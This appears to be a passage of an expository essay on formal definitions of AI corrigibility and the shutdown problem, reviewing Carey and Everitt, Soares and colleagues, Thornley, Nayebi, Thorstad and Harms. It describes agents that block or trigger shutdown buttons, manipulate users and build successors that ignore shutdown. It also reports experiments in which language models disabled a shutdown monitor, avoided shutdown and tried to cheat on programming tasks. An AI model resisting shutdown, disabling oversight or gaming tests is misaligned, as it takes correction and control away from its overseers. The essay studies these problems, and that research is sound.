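The proof that instructable policies are shutdown aligned reuses the argument about benefit. If the system would do worse than being off, a vigilant user asks it to stop and it stops, which is all that shutdown alignment requires. The argument doesn't rely on caution, and it involves only requests that users actually make, so it works for the weak version too.

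In the other direction, Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned policy is weakly instructable if it meets four extra conditions. It must be cautious, it must not shut down in every case, its second decision must determine whether it shuts down, and it must be uncertain about the user's values. The idea is that an aligned system has to stop in every case where stopping is better. If it can't rule out that a request comes from such a case, it has to stop, even if it thinks the user is probably mistaken.

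Manipulate-invert is not a counterexample, because its chatbot is certain what the user wants. Its manipulation always works, so a user who asks it to stop must want it to continue. If the manipulation instead failed to reverse one request in ten, 10% of the manipulated users who asked the chatbot to stop would want it to stop, as would 90% of those who asked it to continue. An aligned chatbot that had manipulated its user would have to shut down in both cases. The only aligned policies would then be to shut down every time or to obey the user without manipulating them.

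The paper's formula for the uncertainty condition doesn't match its prose. In the prose, shutdown might be the better option if the user asks for it or is not vigilant. In the formula, if there is any chance of either, shutdown might be the better option in every situation the system could observe. An aligned system would then have to shut down every time, which another condition forbids. The theorem as written therefore covers only systems that nobody ever asks to shut down, and these are trivially weakly obedient because they have no requests to obey. To match the prose, the formula would have to apply to each situation separately and compare shutdown with continuing to run.

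### Whether people can change their minds

Turner's idea suggests testing whether people are really in control by asking what would happen if they wanted something else. Carey and Everitt formalize this by changing the user's utility function and, where necessary, the way the user makes requests. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if E[U] ≥ E[U_off] after each one.

Some changes would defeat any system that relies on instructions. For example, users might come to dislike the chatbot and also stop paying attention to it. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that a user who was vigilant before the change is still vigilant after it. They prove that, for these changes, a policy is non-obstructive exactly when it is obedient and the user is vigilant under it.

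One direction of the proof is short. Obedience depends on what the system does once the request is set to "shut down", not on why anyone would make that request, so changing the user's values does not affect whether the system obeys. The user is still vigilant by assumption. The earlier argument then shows that the policy does at least as well as being off.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt imagine a user who would be badly hurt by that particular failure. Suppose a chatbot disobeys in one conversation out of 1,000, and its users lose 2,000 whenever it does. Even if every other conversation is worth 1 to them, their average is 0.999 − 2, or about −1. A chatbot that is off cannot disobey, so the penalty does not reduce the value of shutdown. However rare the disobedience, some penalty is large enough to make the policy worse than being off. The same method works if the user is not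 always vigilant.

In a comment on Turner's proposal, Michael Dennis had suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. The theorem partly confirms this, but only for changes that preserve vigilance, and it does not require caution.

Shutdown alignment gives no such protection. Suppose users stop caring about the conversation and just want the chatbot to do as they ask. Carey and Everitt report only the average utilities, which are consistent with a utility of 1 when the chatbot follows the request and −1 when it doesn't. Under manipulate-invert, the chatbot always does the opposite, so the expected utility is −1. If somebody turned it off instead, only half of the users would get what they asked for, and the average would be 0, so the policy is worse than shutdown. Respect-obey has an expected utility of 1 after the same change.

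A chatbot can fail in a similar way without being designed to reverse requests, if it is wrong about how its users behave. If the users' values are the same as before but the manipulation doesn't work on them, manipulate-invert keeps the chatbot running for those who want it to stop and shuts it down for the rest. Its expected utility is then −½, compared with 0 for shutdown.

Carey and Everitt give a more realistic version, in which an agent learns what a person wants from their behavior. The person has three possible preferences, and manipulation may or may not distort how they report them. The agent picks whichever policy is best for the kind of person it expects. Its expected utility is slightly more than ⅔ if it has guessed right and −⅔ if it has guessed wrong. An agent that doesn't manipulate and does as the person asks gives up the small gain but gets ⅔ either way.

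### What the prose had hidden

The original four requirements don't clearly show the need for caution. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system converts patient records into a format that only it can read. While it runs, the hospital is slightly worse off than before, with a utility of −1. If anyone turns it off, the staff lose the records, and the utility is −10. The system arguably meets all four requirements, since it would obey a request to shut down, it deceives nobody, and its off switch works. But it has avoided shutdown by making itself indispensable, because vigilant staff would have no reason to request a shutdown that leaves the hospital worse off. Caution excludes this system because E[U_off] is −10.

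This case also shows that there are two versions of non-obstruction. Turner compares switching an AI on with never switching it on. By that standard the hospital system is obstructive, because the hospital ends up at −1 with it and would have been at 0 without it. Carey and Everitt instead compare leaving the system running with shutting it down after its first decision. By their standard it is not obstructive, because shutdown would have led to −10.

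Formalizing instructability also revealed that it depends on the user as well as the system, so nobody can certify a chatbot as instructable by inspecting the chatbot alone. Suppose respect-obey serves users who always click "continue" without thinking. The chatbot is still obedient and non-manipulative, but it now harms every user who dislikes the conversation, and it is no longer instructable. With such users, a chatbot that sees only their requests is instructable only if it always shuts down.

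Similarly, Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people implies the other. A corrigible system can do harm if nobody corrects it, and a system can do good while ignoring instructions, as manipulate-invert does for its original users. An instructable system is always beneficial only because its definition includes the vigilant user and the harmless shutdown.

The original requirements also mix what a system does with what it intends. Soares and colleagues wrote that a corrigible system must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Suppose two chatbots each tell a long, funny story just as the user is about to leave, one to keep the user talking and the other because the user asked for a story earlier. The effect on the user is the same, but only the first chatbot is attempting to manipulate. Carey and Everitt, whose conditions don't distinguish between the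 two, conclude that formalizing the original idea directly would probably require a formal definition of intent.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, defines two kinds of incentive that help describe the difference. An agent has an instrumental control incentive when it can gain utility by influencing something, such as whether the user leaves. An impact incentive also covers influence that is only a side effect. Side effects matter here because, as *Corrigibility Transformation* notes, an AI could prevent its own shutdown without intending to. It would then fail the obedience condition even though it had not tried to prevent shutdown.

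Carey and Everitt prefer definitions based on behaviour partly because people can test them without looking inside the system. But obedience has to hold with probability 1, and testing can't establish that. If a chatbot obeys all of 3,000 randomly chosen test requests, a tester can be 95% confident only that it disobeys fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests. As the example with the penalty of 2,000 showed, even that rate could be too high for some users.

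### What the definitions leave out

Shutdown instructability still permits a lot of manipulation. A system under a vigilant user can't use threats or lies to avoid a shutdown that the user needs, but it can influence the user's mood, preferences or decisions about other things if its overall effect is good enough. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user would let it continue because the cure outweighs the manipulation, even though the second of the original requirements forbids such manipulation.

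A chatbot that always shuts itself down is instructable too, even if it manipulates the user first. It is never worse than being off, so the user never has a reason to ask for shutdown. The definition therefore doesn't require any of the active help that Christiano had in mind. It also doesn't cover corrections other than shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation*, by contrast, uses a strict definition under which an agent must accept updates to any goal at any time, and suggests that weaker versions may be enough for some purposes.

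Using the variable S also involves assuming that it is clear what it means for a system to be off. This is clear enough for a chatbot, but suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off a system that has passed its work to other systems might achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt suggest that, ideally, a system that shuts down would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly, but they do not formalize this.

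Some researchers doubt that corrigibility has a useful exact definition. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* is an essay about how to build an AI that can talk to people without manipulating their desires. Its author guesses that corrigibility, agency, empowerment and similar concepts have no "True Name", or at least none that would help with this problem.

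Vigilance and caution are also hard to apply in practice because both refer to U, the user's true utility. Anyone who knew U could build a system that maximizes it directly and would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan before a person decides, or penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects. Nayebi makes the same criticism of their definitions and proposes a design in which deferring to people and keeping the off switch working take strict priority over the task. Corrigibility in this design does not require knowing U, but Nayebi's proof that the design benefits people still assumes a vigilant human and a harmless shutdown.

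## Checking whether the requirements can all hold: the shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability describes how a system should behave, but not why an agent with its own goal would behave that way. A list of requirements for such an agent is consistent if at least one possible agent meets all of them. Each requirement can sound reasonable even if the list is inconsistent, and this is easy to miss in prose because the writer doesn't have to describe an agent that meets them all.

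The best-known case in alignment is the shutdown problem, which asks for an agent that responds to a shutdown button and leaves people in charge of it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five requirements:

- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
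- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

### An agent that earns 100 points for shutting down

Suppose an agent's ordinary goal is to make paperclips. The agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses it, the agent scores one point per paperclip. If somebody does, it scores 100 points for shutting down and nothing for anything else, so it always shuts down when the button is pressed.

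The trouble comes earlier, in its first action. Suppose people press the button half the time. The agent can leave the button alone, press it at no cost, or block it, which makes a press impossible but uses up a fifth of its wire. Its expected scores depend on how many paperclips it could make:

| Possible paperclips | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 800 | 100 |
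| 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 55 | 8 | 100 |

The agent blocks the button when the supply of wire is good and presses the button itself when the supply is poor. In the middle row, it has nothing to gain from either action.

Changing the 100-point payoff for shutdown doesn't help much. An agent that could make 1,000 paperclips blocks the button if shutdown is worth less than 600 points, and presses it if shutdown is worth more than 1,000. If blocking the button meant losing only 10 paperclips instead of 200, the agent would block it whenever shutdown was worth less than 980. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any costly way of making a press less likely, some shutdown payoff is low enough that the agent will use it, and for any costly way of making a press more likely, some payoff is high enough. They point out that an agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach its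 button might do harm on purpose to get someone to press it.

Designers could also subtract points when the agent blocks its shutdown. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still gain from influencing its programmers, so it would look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to look for such methods.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI would normally try to take control of the guard or the explosives. Armstrong proposes adjusting its utility function so that it doesn't care whether the explosives go off. For an event with two possible outcomes, the adjustment leaves utilities unchanged after one outcome and adds a constant to them after the other, so that the average utility is the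 same for both.

Soares and colleagues apply a version of this to the button. Let U_N be the utility function for the ordinary goal and U_S one that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a compensating term, which depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

For the agent that could make 1,000 paperclips, the term is 1,000 − 100 = 900, so shutting down is worth 100 + 900 = 1,000, the same as carrying on. For the agent that could make 10, the term is −90, so shutting down and carrying on are both worth 10. If a delivery of wire doubles the possible output, the term changes so that the payoff for shutdown doubles too.

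With this term, the agent still shuts down after the button is pressed, because the term is the same whatever the agent does next. The agent also won't give up even one paperclip to make a press more or less likely. But two kinds of failure remain.

One problem is that the agent may build other systems that ignore the shutdown button. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would reduce the agent's output from 1,000 paperclips to 999. Without that feature, pressing the button would lead to a disaster with a value of −1,000,000 under U_S. The compensating term would then rise to 1,001,000, so the agent would still get 1,000 if the button were pressed. With the feature, it would get 999. The agent therefore leaves the feature out, however low the disaster's value is under U_S.

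The other failure is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed after bad news. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average of U_N given no press is 10. The compensating term makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. It would also remove any device that presses the button after heads.

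Armstrong had recommended using an event whose probability stays fixed, such as a quantum measurement, but the agent can influence when somebody presses a button. Soares and colleagues thought this failure might be fixable, perhaps by asking what would happen if nobody pressed the button instead of averaging over the cases where nobody does. The first method is like forcing the lawnmower's sensor to read "grey", while the second is like seeing it read "grey".

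They considered the machinery harder to fix, because two of the requirements conflict directly there. If "otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal" means that the agent acts exactly like a paperclip maximizer until somebody presses the button, it can't spend even one paperclip on a safer successor. If it may spend some, the requirements need to specify how many, because an agent allowed to spend as many as it takes might use up everything it has on repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

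### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues tried particular utility functions and found faults in them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead asked what any agent would do if it met certain general conditions. In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These choices change only the probability of a press, say to 50%, 10% and 90%, and not what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions, which are roughly as follows:

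- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between results that it likes equally.
- It predicts its own later choices and takes them into account now.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to tamper with the button, only what happens as a result.

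An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the result of staying on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the result of shutting down.

The agent can look ahead, so it can treat each choice as a gamble between staying on and shutting down. It doesn't care about tampering in itself, so staying on is equally good whether or not it has interfered with the button. Preventing a press gives it a 90% chance of staying on, leaving the button alone gives 50%, and causing a press gives 10%. An agent that prefers staying on also prefers a higher chance of it, so it prevents the press. The other assumptions cover details, such as cases where the agent would carry on in different but equally good ways after different choices.

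The first theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows that such an agent is hard to design if its preferences are complete, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent could make zero to five paperclips before either an early or a late shutdown, and always prefers more when the timing is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early result with a late one. Each early result can be exactly as good as at most one late result, because if three paperclips early were as good as two late, they would have to be worse than three late. The agent can therefore be indifferent in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more it prefers one timing, and by the first theorem it may act on that preference.

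The third theorem is about what an agent would give up to prevent shutdown. For example, an agent might prefer making 101 paperclips tomorrow to making 50 today, and be indifferent between being idle for a day and being switched off for a day. That agent would give up today's 50 paperclips to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from making tomorrow's 101. More patient agents would give up more, and an agent with no patience would not be very useful.

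### Nayebi's result about a single reward

Nayebi considers agents that maximize a stream of rewards, where a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much, and shows that no single reward signal can make such an agent meet all five requirements across a whole class of environments. Each environment in the class has an "off" action, after which all rewards are 0; a "rewire" action, which permanently replaces later rewards with a number more than twice as large as any ordinary reward; and some catastrophic states that earn positive rewards.

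The proof has three steps. First, an agent that expects positive rewards from continuing will not choose "off". Second, it will choose "rewire" whenever it can, because with γ = 0.9 and ordinary rewards of at most 1, its total from ordinary rewards cannot exceed 10, while a rewired reward of 3 at every step gives 30. Third, if a valuable resource lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent will pass through that state to reach the resource.

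These steps differ in strength. The model contains no request from a person, so an agent that doesn't choose "off" has only kept running without being asked to stop. The catastrophe step works only if the agent cannot rewire first, because the resource adds nothing after rewiring. The rewiring step is the strongest, since an agent that abandons its task to inflate its rewards clearly isn't pursuing its ordinary goal. But this depends on what the agent maximizes. Soares and colleagues describe agents that judge the future by their current utility function and therefore protect it from change. Such an agent would not rewire itself, because rewiring makes no paperclips.

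Nayebi's alternative has five rewards, for waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. It adds them up, with weights set so that the lower-weighted ones can't outweigh waiting. If task rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. An assistant that acts without approval loses 14 points for not waiting and can gain at most 13 from truthfulness, low impact and the task together.

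The five rewards are still added into a single number, so having five does not by itself avoid the impossibility. The assistant in this game can only act, wait or switch itself off, so it has no "rewire" action. The largest reward is for waiting itself. Nayebi extends the guarantee to longer interactions and to agents that create others, provided the new agents inherit the same five rewards. The conditions for this cannot hold if γ is one half or more, unless designers also limit the size of the rewards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives shutdown commands strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying one.

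### Giving up complete preferences

A person may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after a law firm raises its offer slightly. This is a gap in the person's preferences rather than exact indifference, because someone who was exactly indifferent would prefer law after the raise.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, argues that the shutdown problem calls for gaps of this kind. When nobody presses the button, the agent should make an effort to produce 11 paperclips instead of 10. It should make no effort to swap either result for a shutdown, or the reverse. If it were exactly indifferent in both comparisons, 10 paperclips would be as good to it as 11, contradicting its preference for 11. No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences, because it gives every result a number, so the agent must either prefer one of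 any two results or be exactly indifferent between them.

But an agent with gaps might still manipulate the button. Suppose that of 100 possible cases, 50 end in shutdown, 25 with 10 paperclips and 25 with 11. The agent could cause a press in ten of the cases that would have ended with 10 paperclips, and prevent a press in ten of the cases that would have ended in shutdown, making 11 paperclips in those instead. There are still 50 shutdowns, but now 35 cases end with 11 paperclips and only 15 with 10. The agent prefers this result, but people have lost control over which cases end in shutdown. The post calls this "trammelling".

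In the comments, Thornley proposes a further rule that the agent should reject an option if another would do better no matter when shutdown comes. Suppose that leaving the button alone gives 1 point if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, while blocking it gives 0 and 2 because blocking uses up resources. Blocking makes a late shutdown more likely, but it does worse in both cases, so the agent rejects it. Thornley argues that trammelling can fill gaps in the agent's preferences but cannot reverse existing ones.

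The rule ignores how likely shutdown is at each time. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that an agent built this way can perform worse, and that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

### Giving up goals about results

*Corrigibility Transformation* instead changes when the agent is rewarded and what it is rewarded for. In its main example, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a target. The direct route passes a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables the tile.

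The method first lets the agent refuse any request at no cost, which removes the reason for the detour. It then gives the agent a new goal that looks only at the immediate reward. For each action, this reward is the value the action would have had under the original goal if the agent refused requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. With made-up values and a bonus of 0.1, the result is as follows:

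| Route and response to a request | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The best choice is now to go directly and accept any request. The method also removes the incentive to build the arm in the coin example. An agent that imagines refusing the request still faces a fair coin, so the arm doesn't raise its expected utility above 5.

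The paper proves that the new goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before a request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal does not reward the agent for keeping that goal, and that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal. The method does not discourage the agent from preventing requests in ways that leave its performance unchanged, so designers have to ensure that interference reduces performance at least slightly. An extension makes the agent build only corrigible successors, but it assumes that somebody already knows which actions would create successors that are not corrigible.

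The paper also tests the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when their instructions said they could, but only 1% of the time when the instructions described the transformed goal instead. With the transformed goal, they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases. This is the intended result, because the method changes how an agent responds to shutdown, not what it tries to achieve. The experiment changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show what training on such a goal would do.

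Another option is to drop the requirement that the agent not seek shutdown. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving agents the goal of being shut down. An agent with this goal that escaped human control would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. The paper argues that the danger of such an agent manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest.

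### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but doubts that it shows much about catastrophic risk. Thorstad's version of the problem requires the agent to shut down when asked in certain circumstances, not to try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. It drops the ban on causing shutdown because an agent that is about to do something terrible might do well to encourage people to stop it. For arguments about existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, so the requirement is much narrower than obeying the button every time.

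Thorstad then distinguishes unconditional preferences from conditional ones. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk prefers to eat it, but drops it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to stay on until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to shut down. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that has received no such request.

A shutdown request could change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it might be evidence of danger. Suppose carrying on is worth 1,000 to the agent and a catastrophe would subtract 5,000. If the agent puts the risk at 1%, carrying on is worth 950. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 30%, carrying on is worth −500, and it would rather be off. Second, tampering after a request goes against someone's wishes. An agent that respects people's wishes is then no longer indifferent between obeying and tampering, so Thornley's last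 assumption fails.

Both points depend on what the agent cares about. An agent that values only paperclips may learn from a shutdown request that people are in danger and still have no reason to stop. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximizes people's internal satisfaction. It would want to find out which drugs please people most, but would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them. Thorstad recognizes that indifference to human preferences would undermine the reply, and argues that people who expect catastrophe should have to defend the assumption that the agent will be indifferent. Caring about the right things may not be enough. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI and a person have the same payoffs but different information, and the AI can still have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

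Experiments give the reply some support. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. This evidence is limited, because nothing in the task was dangerous and all three models date from 2025.

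Thorstad's last objection is about performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length and to choose at random between lengths. Their agents collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. With only two lengths, however, the loss never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent collects.

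The ordinary agent gets its extra coins by delaying its own shutdown, which the original requirements forbid. Part of the loss in coins therefore comes from the requirements, whatever method the designers use. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, which Thornley's theorem cannot show.

### Finding the faulty assumption

An impossibility proof shows that a set of statements cannot all be true, but not which of them to give up. The statements always cover more than the informal concept, because the proof must also include a model of the agent and its surroundings. Few people would explain corrigibility by saying that the agent must be able to compare every pair of outcomes, but using a utility function assumes this. Nayebi's "rewire" action is also part of the model, and dropping it would not change the ordinary idea of corrigibility.

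By contrast, the conflict over the machinery requires only a strict reading of "otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal", not a theory of rational choice. Here the informal concept was incomplete because nobody had said how much of its ordinary goal an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors under control.

An agent that met every requirement would prove the list consistent, so any proof of impossibility must have relied on an extra assumption. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that its method meets four of the five requirements, and that an extension meets the fifth, which concerns successors. But its agent plans as though it will refuse every shutdown request. A surgical robot with such a goal might begin an operation that would be dangerous to interrupt, even when a shutdown request was likely. Someone who thinks a corrigible robot should wait would say that the method meets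 a different set of requirements, and the paper's proof cannot show that they are wrong.

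## What a flawed, failed or split definition shows

A proof about corrigibility is only as useful as its definition of corrigibility. In 2024 Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a formula intended to measure corrigibility. A year later he found that an AI with the highest possible score by this formula would ruin the world.

### A formula that rewards ruin

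Harms thinks nobody should build a superintelligent AI yet, but that developers who insist on trying should aim only for corrigibility. In a podcast debate hosted by Liron Shapira, he describes a corrigible agent as one that robustly keeps its "principal", the person or group in charge, in control. Being easy to correct is not enough. Developers can change GPT-5, a 2025 language model, because it is too weak to stop them, and Harms does not count it as corrigible. Accepting shutdown is not enough either, because the agent might still manipulate people.

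In 2024 Harms argued for expressing corrigibility in mathematics because a formula lets people work out what an agent would do in a toy model. In prose, he argued, it is easy to skip over problems by imagining that a corrigible AI will behave like a helpful human servant. He also warned that explicit measures tend to blind people to similar but better concepts, and he did not recommend training an AI on his own measure.

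The formula measures a person's power, meaning roughly how far the world turns out the way they want because of what they do. An earlier version compared the result of the person's action with the result of doing nothing. Harms rejected it after imagining an AI that reads Alice's body language and, as soon as she does anything at all, rearranges the world to suit her. Alice gets what she wants, but it makes no difference which action she chooses. In simplified form, the replacement is

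power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) ] − E[ v(f(v′, v′)) ]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and f is the AI's rule for deciding what happens. The first input to f is the values the person really has, and the second is the values their action expresses. In the first term, a person with values v′ acts, as if by mistake, on v, while in the second they act on their own values. Each term averages how good the result is according to v. The first term is high if the AI responds to what people do, even when it can tell that they want something else. Harms subtracted the second term as a baseline so that someone whose actions change nothing has zero power.

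He tried the measure on an example in which servants bring a queen her food. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90% of the time. Her power is about 31 with clumsy servants, who bring what she orders 70% of the time, and about 57 with perfect servants. If the servants ignore her orders and bring what they can tell she wants, her power is 0, although she always gets pizza. All three results fit the ordinary idea of power.

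The formula fails when the AI compares the values a person's action expresses with the person's real values. Suppose there are two equally likely sets of values. Under either set, an outcome is worth 1 if the AI serves that set, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if the world is ruined. An obedient rule serves whichever values the person's action expresses. A ruinous rule does the same if the expressed values differ from the person's real values, but ruins the world if they match.

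| The two sets of values drawn | Obedient rule | Ruinous rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Different | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When the two sets are the same, both terms describe the same event, so the ruin cancels out. When they differ, the ruin appears only in the second term, where the minus sign turns it into a gain, so a worse disaster scores even higher. If ruin is worth −1,000, the ruinous rule scores 500.5. Real people usually act on their own values, so an AI with this rule would ruin the world almost every time.

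Harms had reasoned in 2024 that an AI that sees only v′ in the subtracted term cannot aim its harm at v in particular. That is true, but the AI can still do something that almost any set of values counts as terrible. His complete measure also included a factor that falls if the AI changes people's values, but an AI can ruin the world without doing that first.

Harms found the error while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. None of the other researchers who had read the formula seemed to have noticed it, though he adds that few people had checked the mathematics closely. Readers did find other faults. One pointed out that the factor protecting people's values would also stop the AI from defending them against manipulation by somebody else.

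The obvious repair is to drop the subtracted term, which gives the obedient rule a score of 1 and the ruinous rule −4.5. But Harms expects this version to go wrong when instructions are unclear. If an AI with more resources would serve most possible values better, an AI that cannot tell what someone wants might gather resources until it can.

Harms also considered keeping the subtraction but replacing the real values in the second term with a third, unrelated set. The obedient rule then scores 0.5 and the ruinous rule 0.25, which is the right order. This version is still faulty, because an AI that gives people what they ask for, in a way that the other set of values counts as ruin, scores 5.5. He decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale.

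He still considers corrigibility a promising target, and the error gives little reason to doubt that, since nobody would call the ruinous rule corrigible. The error was found because the formula yields a result even for a person who acts on values they don't have, a case that the phrase "empower the principal" leaves open. But it took a year for anyone to work out that result.

### What a computer-checked proof certifies

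Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Somebody writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a computer checks every step of the proof. By 2026, AI systems were writing many such proofs, some far too long for a person to read. Once Lean has accepted a proof, people can know that the statement follows from the definitions without reading the proof, but someone still has to read the definitions and the statement to know what has been proved.

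Suppose a researcher enters Harms's formula in Lean under the name "corrigibility" and proves that the ruinous rule scores 5.5. Lean would accept the proof whatever the formula was called, because names play no part in the check.

The mismatch can be harder to see. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another never gives a result below 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. If a researcher used these numbers to define an action's net benefit as its benefits minus its harms, every action whose harms outweigh its benefits would have a net benefit of 0. Lean would then accept a proof that no action has a negative net benefit.

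Carey and Everitt's theorem about uncertain systems has a similar mismatch between a formula and the prose describing it. The theorem is true as written, so a computer check would not reveal the mismatch.

Lean can still help people test a definition if they try to prove something they expect to follow from it. Harms expected that an AI maximizing his measure would be obedient and deferential. Anyone who tried to prove this in Lean for the example with two sets of values would fail, and might discover the ruinous rule while looking for the missing step. This works only for expectations that somebody thinks to write down. Letting the same AI write both the definitions and the proof is also riskier, since it may choose definitions that make the proof easy.

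### Carnap's account of explication

No one can prove that a definition fits an informal concept, because the concept is not exact enough to appear in a proof. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended judging a definition by how well it serves a purpose. He used "explication" to mean replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that is useful in some theory.

*Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides explication into two stages. The first is to settle in ordinary language which use of the word is meant, for example by describing cases where it clearly applies and cases where it clearly doesn't. Someone explicating "true" has to say whether they mean true sentences or true friends. The second is to give rules for the new concept in the terms of the theory it is meant for.

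Carnap had four criteria for the result, all of them matters of degree:

- It is similar enough to the old concept to replace it in the contexts that matter.
- It is more exact.
- It is fruitful, which means that people can use it to state many general laws.
- It is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

A good explication may therefore disagree with ordinary judgement about some familiar cases. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, which was adequate for everyday purposes. Biologists replaced it with a concept that excludes whales because that concept was more useful in their theories. Harms's formula also disagrees with ordinary judgement, by giving a high score to an AI that ruins the world, but this doesn't improve any theory.

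Brun explains that because the old concept is inexact, it has no single correct replacement, only more and less adequate ones. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears when stated exactly was not a real one.

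Strawson's objection is harder to dismiss in alignment. Carey and Everitt replaced corrigibility with shutdown instructability, which still permits some manipulation. Someone who was worried about manipulation will still be worried after reading the definition, and that worry was not a confusion about words.

### Two kinds of probability

Carnap thought "probability" needed two explications, one for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and one for how often something happens in the long run.

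Suppose a factory makes trick coins, half of which land heads 70% of the time and half 30%. Someone picks a coin without knowing which kind it is. On the evidence available, the probability that it will land heads on the next toss is 0.5, but its long-run frequency of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3. Both answers are correct, and a statistician may need both. The 0.5 is a degree of confirmation, which measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim about the coin, while the frequency describes the coin itself.

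Philosophers can agree that a concept should be split and still disagree about what to split it into. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Lewis, who agreed in 1980 that there are two concepts of probability but thought Carnap had not chosen quite the right two. Lewis wanted a person's degree of belief in place of the degree of confirmation.

Carnap also overlooked, in his own work, that "confirms" has two meanings. "The evidence confirms the theory" can mean that the theory is probable given the evidence, or that the evidence makes it more probable than before. A medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 15% confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense, because the disease is still improbable. If a result lowers a theory's probability from 99% to 95%, the theory is still probable, so the result confirms it only in the first sense. Carnap admitted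 in the preface to the second edition of his book on probability that parts of the first edition had not distinguished the two meanings.

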